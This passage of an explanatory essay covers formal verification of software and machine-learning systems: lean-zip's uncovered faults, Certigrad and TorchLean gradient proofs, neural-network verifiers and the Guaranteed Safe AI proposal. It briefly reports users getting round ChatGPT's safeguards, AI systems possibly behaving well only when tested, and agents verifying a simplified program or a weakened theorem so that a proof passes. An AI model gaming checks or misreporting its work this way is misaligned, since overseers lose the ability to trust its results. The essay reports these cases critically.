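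The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code didn't check the size stated in the file, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program checks the stated size first.

The theorem about compression remained true throughout. It applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not cover a file an attacker made by hand. It also treats decompression as a mathematical function and assumes that the runtime executes it correctly.

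An OSS-Verify-style theorem about the compiled archive reader would have been false, and trying to prove it should have exposed both faults. The compiled program contains the runtime, so Claude would have had to verify the runtime too. A 156-byte file is also far below the 64 MB limit.

### What the machine models leave out

Proofs about machine code have a trusted base too. Lim and colleagues divide OSS-Verify's into the harness and theorem, the model of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq's checker together with the computer it runs on. The fault in Lean's kernel that let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture belongs with the last of these.

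OpenNET notes that the model omits threads, dynamic linking (loading library code when a program starts) and faulty hardware. The model also describes only RISC-V, while most desktop computers and phones have x64 or ARM processors. The theorem does not apply to the same library compiled for one of those processors, because the machine code is different. The bug fixes usually carry over, because they are changes to the source code.

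The proofs also do not limit how long a program takes to run. The no-crash theorem requires that a program end, but it would still hold if the program took a year to open a small file. In encryption, small differences in running time can reveal a secret key. As cryptographers usually define them, forward secrecy and the other properties proved for Signal concern the messages an attacker sees and the keys an attacker steals, so they do not rule out this kind of leak.

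Many of these limits come from the present models and could be relaxed. For example, the 64 MB bound is a setting, and raising it requires regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof. Lim and colleagues also expect the method to extend to other processors, threads and dynamic linking. Researchers have already completed a multicore proof in Rocq, verifying the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a model with eight RISC-V cores.

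Threads make the proofs much harder. Two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a theorem has to hold for all of them. A more detailed processor model also adds to the trusted base, and someone has to check that it matches real hardware.

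## Neural networks and machine-learning code: what can be stated and proved

A proof that an image-recognition program never crashes would still hold if the program labelled every picture wrongly. The labels come from a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than on rules a programmer wrote.

Suppose a car uses such a network to recognise stop signs. One could try to prove that the training software correctly implements the intended mathematics, that the trained network still reports a stop sign if every pixel changes slightly, or that the car will not injure anyone. None of these statements implies the others, and they need very different proofs. Lemma selection helps mainly with proofs about the training software.

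### Certigrad: a proof that the gradients are right

Training software computes how a network's loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and uses these gradients to reduce the loss. Mistakes in this computation are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make a network learn badly.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe Certigrad, a training system that they wrote and verified in an early version of Lean. They explain their method with the function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer thinks its gradient is 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this. A tactic works out the true gradient from the rules of calculus and leaves the goal

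1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Both sides of the goal are 1/2 at x = 0, so a test at that point would pass. At x = 1, they are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the goal is false. The right side is the formula the programmer should have used.

Certigrad's main theorem covers models that make random choices. In simplified form, it states that

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the model, θ a parameter, X the random values, and E the average over those values. The program's gradient estimates, bprop, average to the true gradient, though any single estimate may be wrong. For example, let X = θ + Z, where Z is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the loss be X². The average loss is θ² + 1, which has gradient 2θ. The program uses one value of Z at a time and returns 2(θ + Z), whose average is 2θ.

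The proof exposed two mistakes in a faster version of the code. It also showed that the specification lacked some conditions, such as the requirement that every node in the model have a unique identifier. The verified program was practical to use. On one model of handwritten digits, it took 7% longer than TensorFlow per pass through the data.

Selsam and colleagues had to build their mathematical library from scratch and assumed standard facts about gradients and integrals as axioms. One false axiom can make every proof worthless. For example, if x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their first draft omitted conditions on when integrals exist, which they added later. A new project can instead cite proved lemmas from Mathlib for much of this material.

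### TorchLean and the lemmas it uses

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, build on Mathlib in this way. TorchLean is a Lean framework modelled on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It represents a network as a graph of operations. One of its theorems states that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, is correct for any graph G whose individual operations have correct derivative rules:

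backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

DG(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and s specifies which combination of outputs to differentiate. For a single output, s is 1 and the result is the ordinary gradient.

A tiny network shows what could go wrong:

y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a)

ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a). At a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, both arguments are positive, so y = a − b and the gradient is 1 for a and −1 for b. In backpropagation, ReLU(2a − b) contributes 2 to the gradient for a, and −ReLU(a) contributes −1. The program must add these contributions to get 1. If it overwrote one with the other, it would return 2 or −1.

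George and colleagues prove a derivative rule for each operation, then add the operations to the graph one at a time and apply the chain rule. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, they use the lemma `hasFDerivAt_affine`, which gives the derivative of any such function. The proofs for other operations use facts about exponentials, sums or division. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so its rule applies only when no argument is 0.

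A selector is well suited to these goals because they concern standard mathematics and Mathlib has many similar lemmas about derivatives. It helps most when someone adds a new operation, because a network built from operations that already have unconditional rules needs no further proof that its gradients are right.

Other parts of machine-learning theory lack the lemmas themselves. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalizes results from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model trained on a sample performs on new data. It describes the required tools as extremely undeveloped in Lean. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) comes with Lean proofs of two of its central theorems, chosen partly because they could be developed from what Mathlib already had. It recommends such proofs for other machine-learning theory papers, particularly self-contained ones about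 simple models.

The gradient theorems in Certigrad and TorchLean are about exact real numbers, whereas computers round their results. Certigrad also relied on an unverified library for matrix operations. TorchLean includes a Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic, but users have to assume that their hardware matches it. Computing with the model is also slow, and one step in designing a controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python.

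### Bounds on a network's outputs

Correct training software can still produce a network that gives dangerous answers. A network verifier therefore tries to prove that the trained network's outputs stay within limits for every input in some range. For the tiny network above, suppose a and b lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that y ≤ 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the range of each quantity separately. Since 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, ReLU(2a − b) lies between 0 and 2. ReLU(a) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are too weak to prove the property. For y to reach 2, a would have to be 1 in ReLU(2a − b) and 0 in ReLU(a), but interval arithmetic does not account for a being the same in both terms.

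Splitting on the sign of 2a − b solves the problem:

- If 2a − b ≥ 0, then y = (2a − b) − a = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If 2a − b < 0, then y = −a, which is at most 0.

In a larger network, the cases multiply. Thirty ReLUs with uncertain signs give over a billion combinations. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by replacing ReLU with straight lines. Between −1 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. With x = 2a − b, this gives

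y ≤ 2(2a − b + 1)/3 − a = (a − 2b + 2)/3 ≤ 1

For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is bounded below by αx. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give y ≥ −1, but α = 1/2 gives y ≥ −b/2 ≥ −1/2, the best possible bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN automatically searches for good values of α and splits the problem into cases when these linear bounds are too loose.

The proof repeatedly uses a few facts about ReLU and inequalities with different numbers. The hard part is choosing the lines and the splits, so searching a library would help little.

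### How large the networks can be

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers. For each of the 3,373 problems in the main track, a verifier had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

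The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. One set of problems includes a network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Transformers are harder to verify because they combine more kinds of operation. Another set of problems uses two image-classifying transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The two transformers classified about 60% of test images correctly, and the property covered changes of only up to 1/255 of the range of each colour value. By comparison, the smaller version of Goedel-Prover, a modest language model by current standards, has 8 billion parameters.

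Even image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to their input can be difficult to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems about six such networks, or 5%.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The competition accepts a verifier's report that a property holds unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

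TorchLean can check such results in Lean, but its own methods are weaker than those of specialised verifiers. On 30 problems about handwritten digits, the best bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an external solver reported 13. Lean can replay the solver's calculations, so users do not have to trust the solver.

AI agents have also helped by writing verifiers. A two-person team used Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems settled and no known wrong answers.

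### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Whether an output causes harm usually depends on its effects on the world, which a network verifier does not model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include those effects in the proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

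Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They argue that developers of AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should have to provide comparable evidence of safety.

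The proposal allows for different levels of rigour. A world model might be a set of cause-and-effect models audited by experts, or a description formally derived from the laws of physics. A specification might cover a few limited properties or everything people want. Since nobody can predict human behaviour exactly, the model can include a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. For example, a self-driving car would have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. A wider range makes the guarantee stronger but harder to achieve, and if the pedestrian may do anything at all, perhaps no moving car could meet it.

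### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Andrew Dickson, in *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, a prover would need far more accurate data about the current state of the world than anyone could collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that one such proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

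Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. The first is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps still guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone therefore has to justify a very small ε, which is difficult for processes that nobody understands well.

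They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need to predict the world accurately. But such a system needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's predictions may also come from a network that people can't interpret or check.

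Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they will be accurate enough to support a strong guarantee.

Writing the specification is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalize, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

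Such results concern the hardest cases, which developers can try to avoid. In the discussion of *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, an advocate of provable safety replied to Dickson that people do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter favoured programs that carry their own proofs but still considered the proposals Dickson criticised wildly unrealistic.

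Max Tegmark describes a verifiable design in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. The guarantee applies to the extracted program, which can then replace the network. Tegmark concludes that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. However, the example relies on a universally accepted definition of addition, and there is no such definition of harmless advice.

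### What cheaper proofs change

The advocate who answered Dickson expected AI to reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026 and thought this would make safety applications possible. Agents have since formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics and proved theorems about widely used software. Those theorems address precisely defined questions, such as whether a program crashes on a processor with known instructions. More efficient proof search helps the verifier in the guaranteed-safety proposal, but it does not establish that the world model is accurate or that the specification covers every important kind of harm.

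*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes a similar distinction for ordinary software, arguing that AI can help write specifications but people still have to know what they want. The essay also estimates that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. Scaling up from the seL4 microkernel, verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The proofs about OSS-Fuzz libraries suggest this estimate was too pessimistic, at least for the limited property of not crashing.

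Choosing lemmas is still part of the difficulty in some projects. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) translates cryptographic Rust code into Lean and uses AI provers on the resulting goals. The provers handled branches in the code and simple arithmetic well, but people had to choose the Mathlib lemmas for algebraic identities, find loop invariants and decide what to assume about external code. A better premise selector could help with the identities, but not with deciding what to assume. The evidence comes from only a few lemmas, and newer agents would probably need less help.

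In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues for proving AI-written code correct. AI has made code easy to generate, so checking it has become a central problem. A Lean proof lets users rely on Lean's kernel instead of the AI that wrote the code.

In January 2026, some experienced proof engineers warned that a valid proof can still be poor work. An agent may find a program too complicated, write a simpler version and verify that instead. It may also prove that a translation preserves a program's behaviour only if the program ends, which makes the theorem useless for detecting infinite loops. The kernel accepts both proofs because every inference is correct.

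Running the original program and its Lean version on the same inputs can reveal that an agent has changed the program. Developers can similarly test a world model by comparing its predictions with events. This works only for situations that have already occurred, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new ones.
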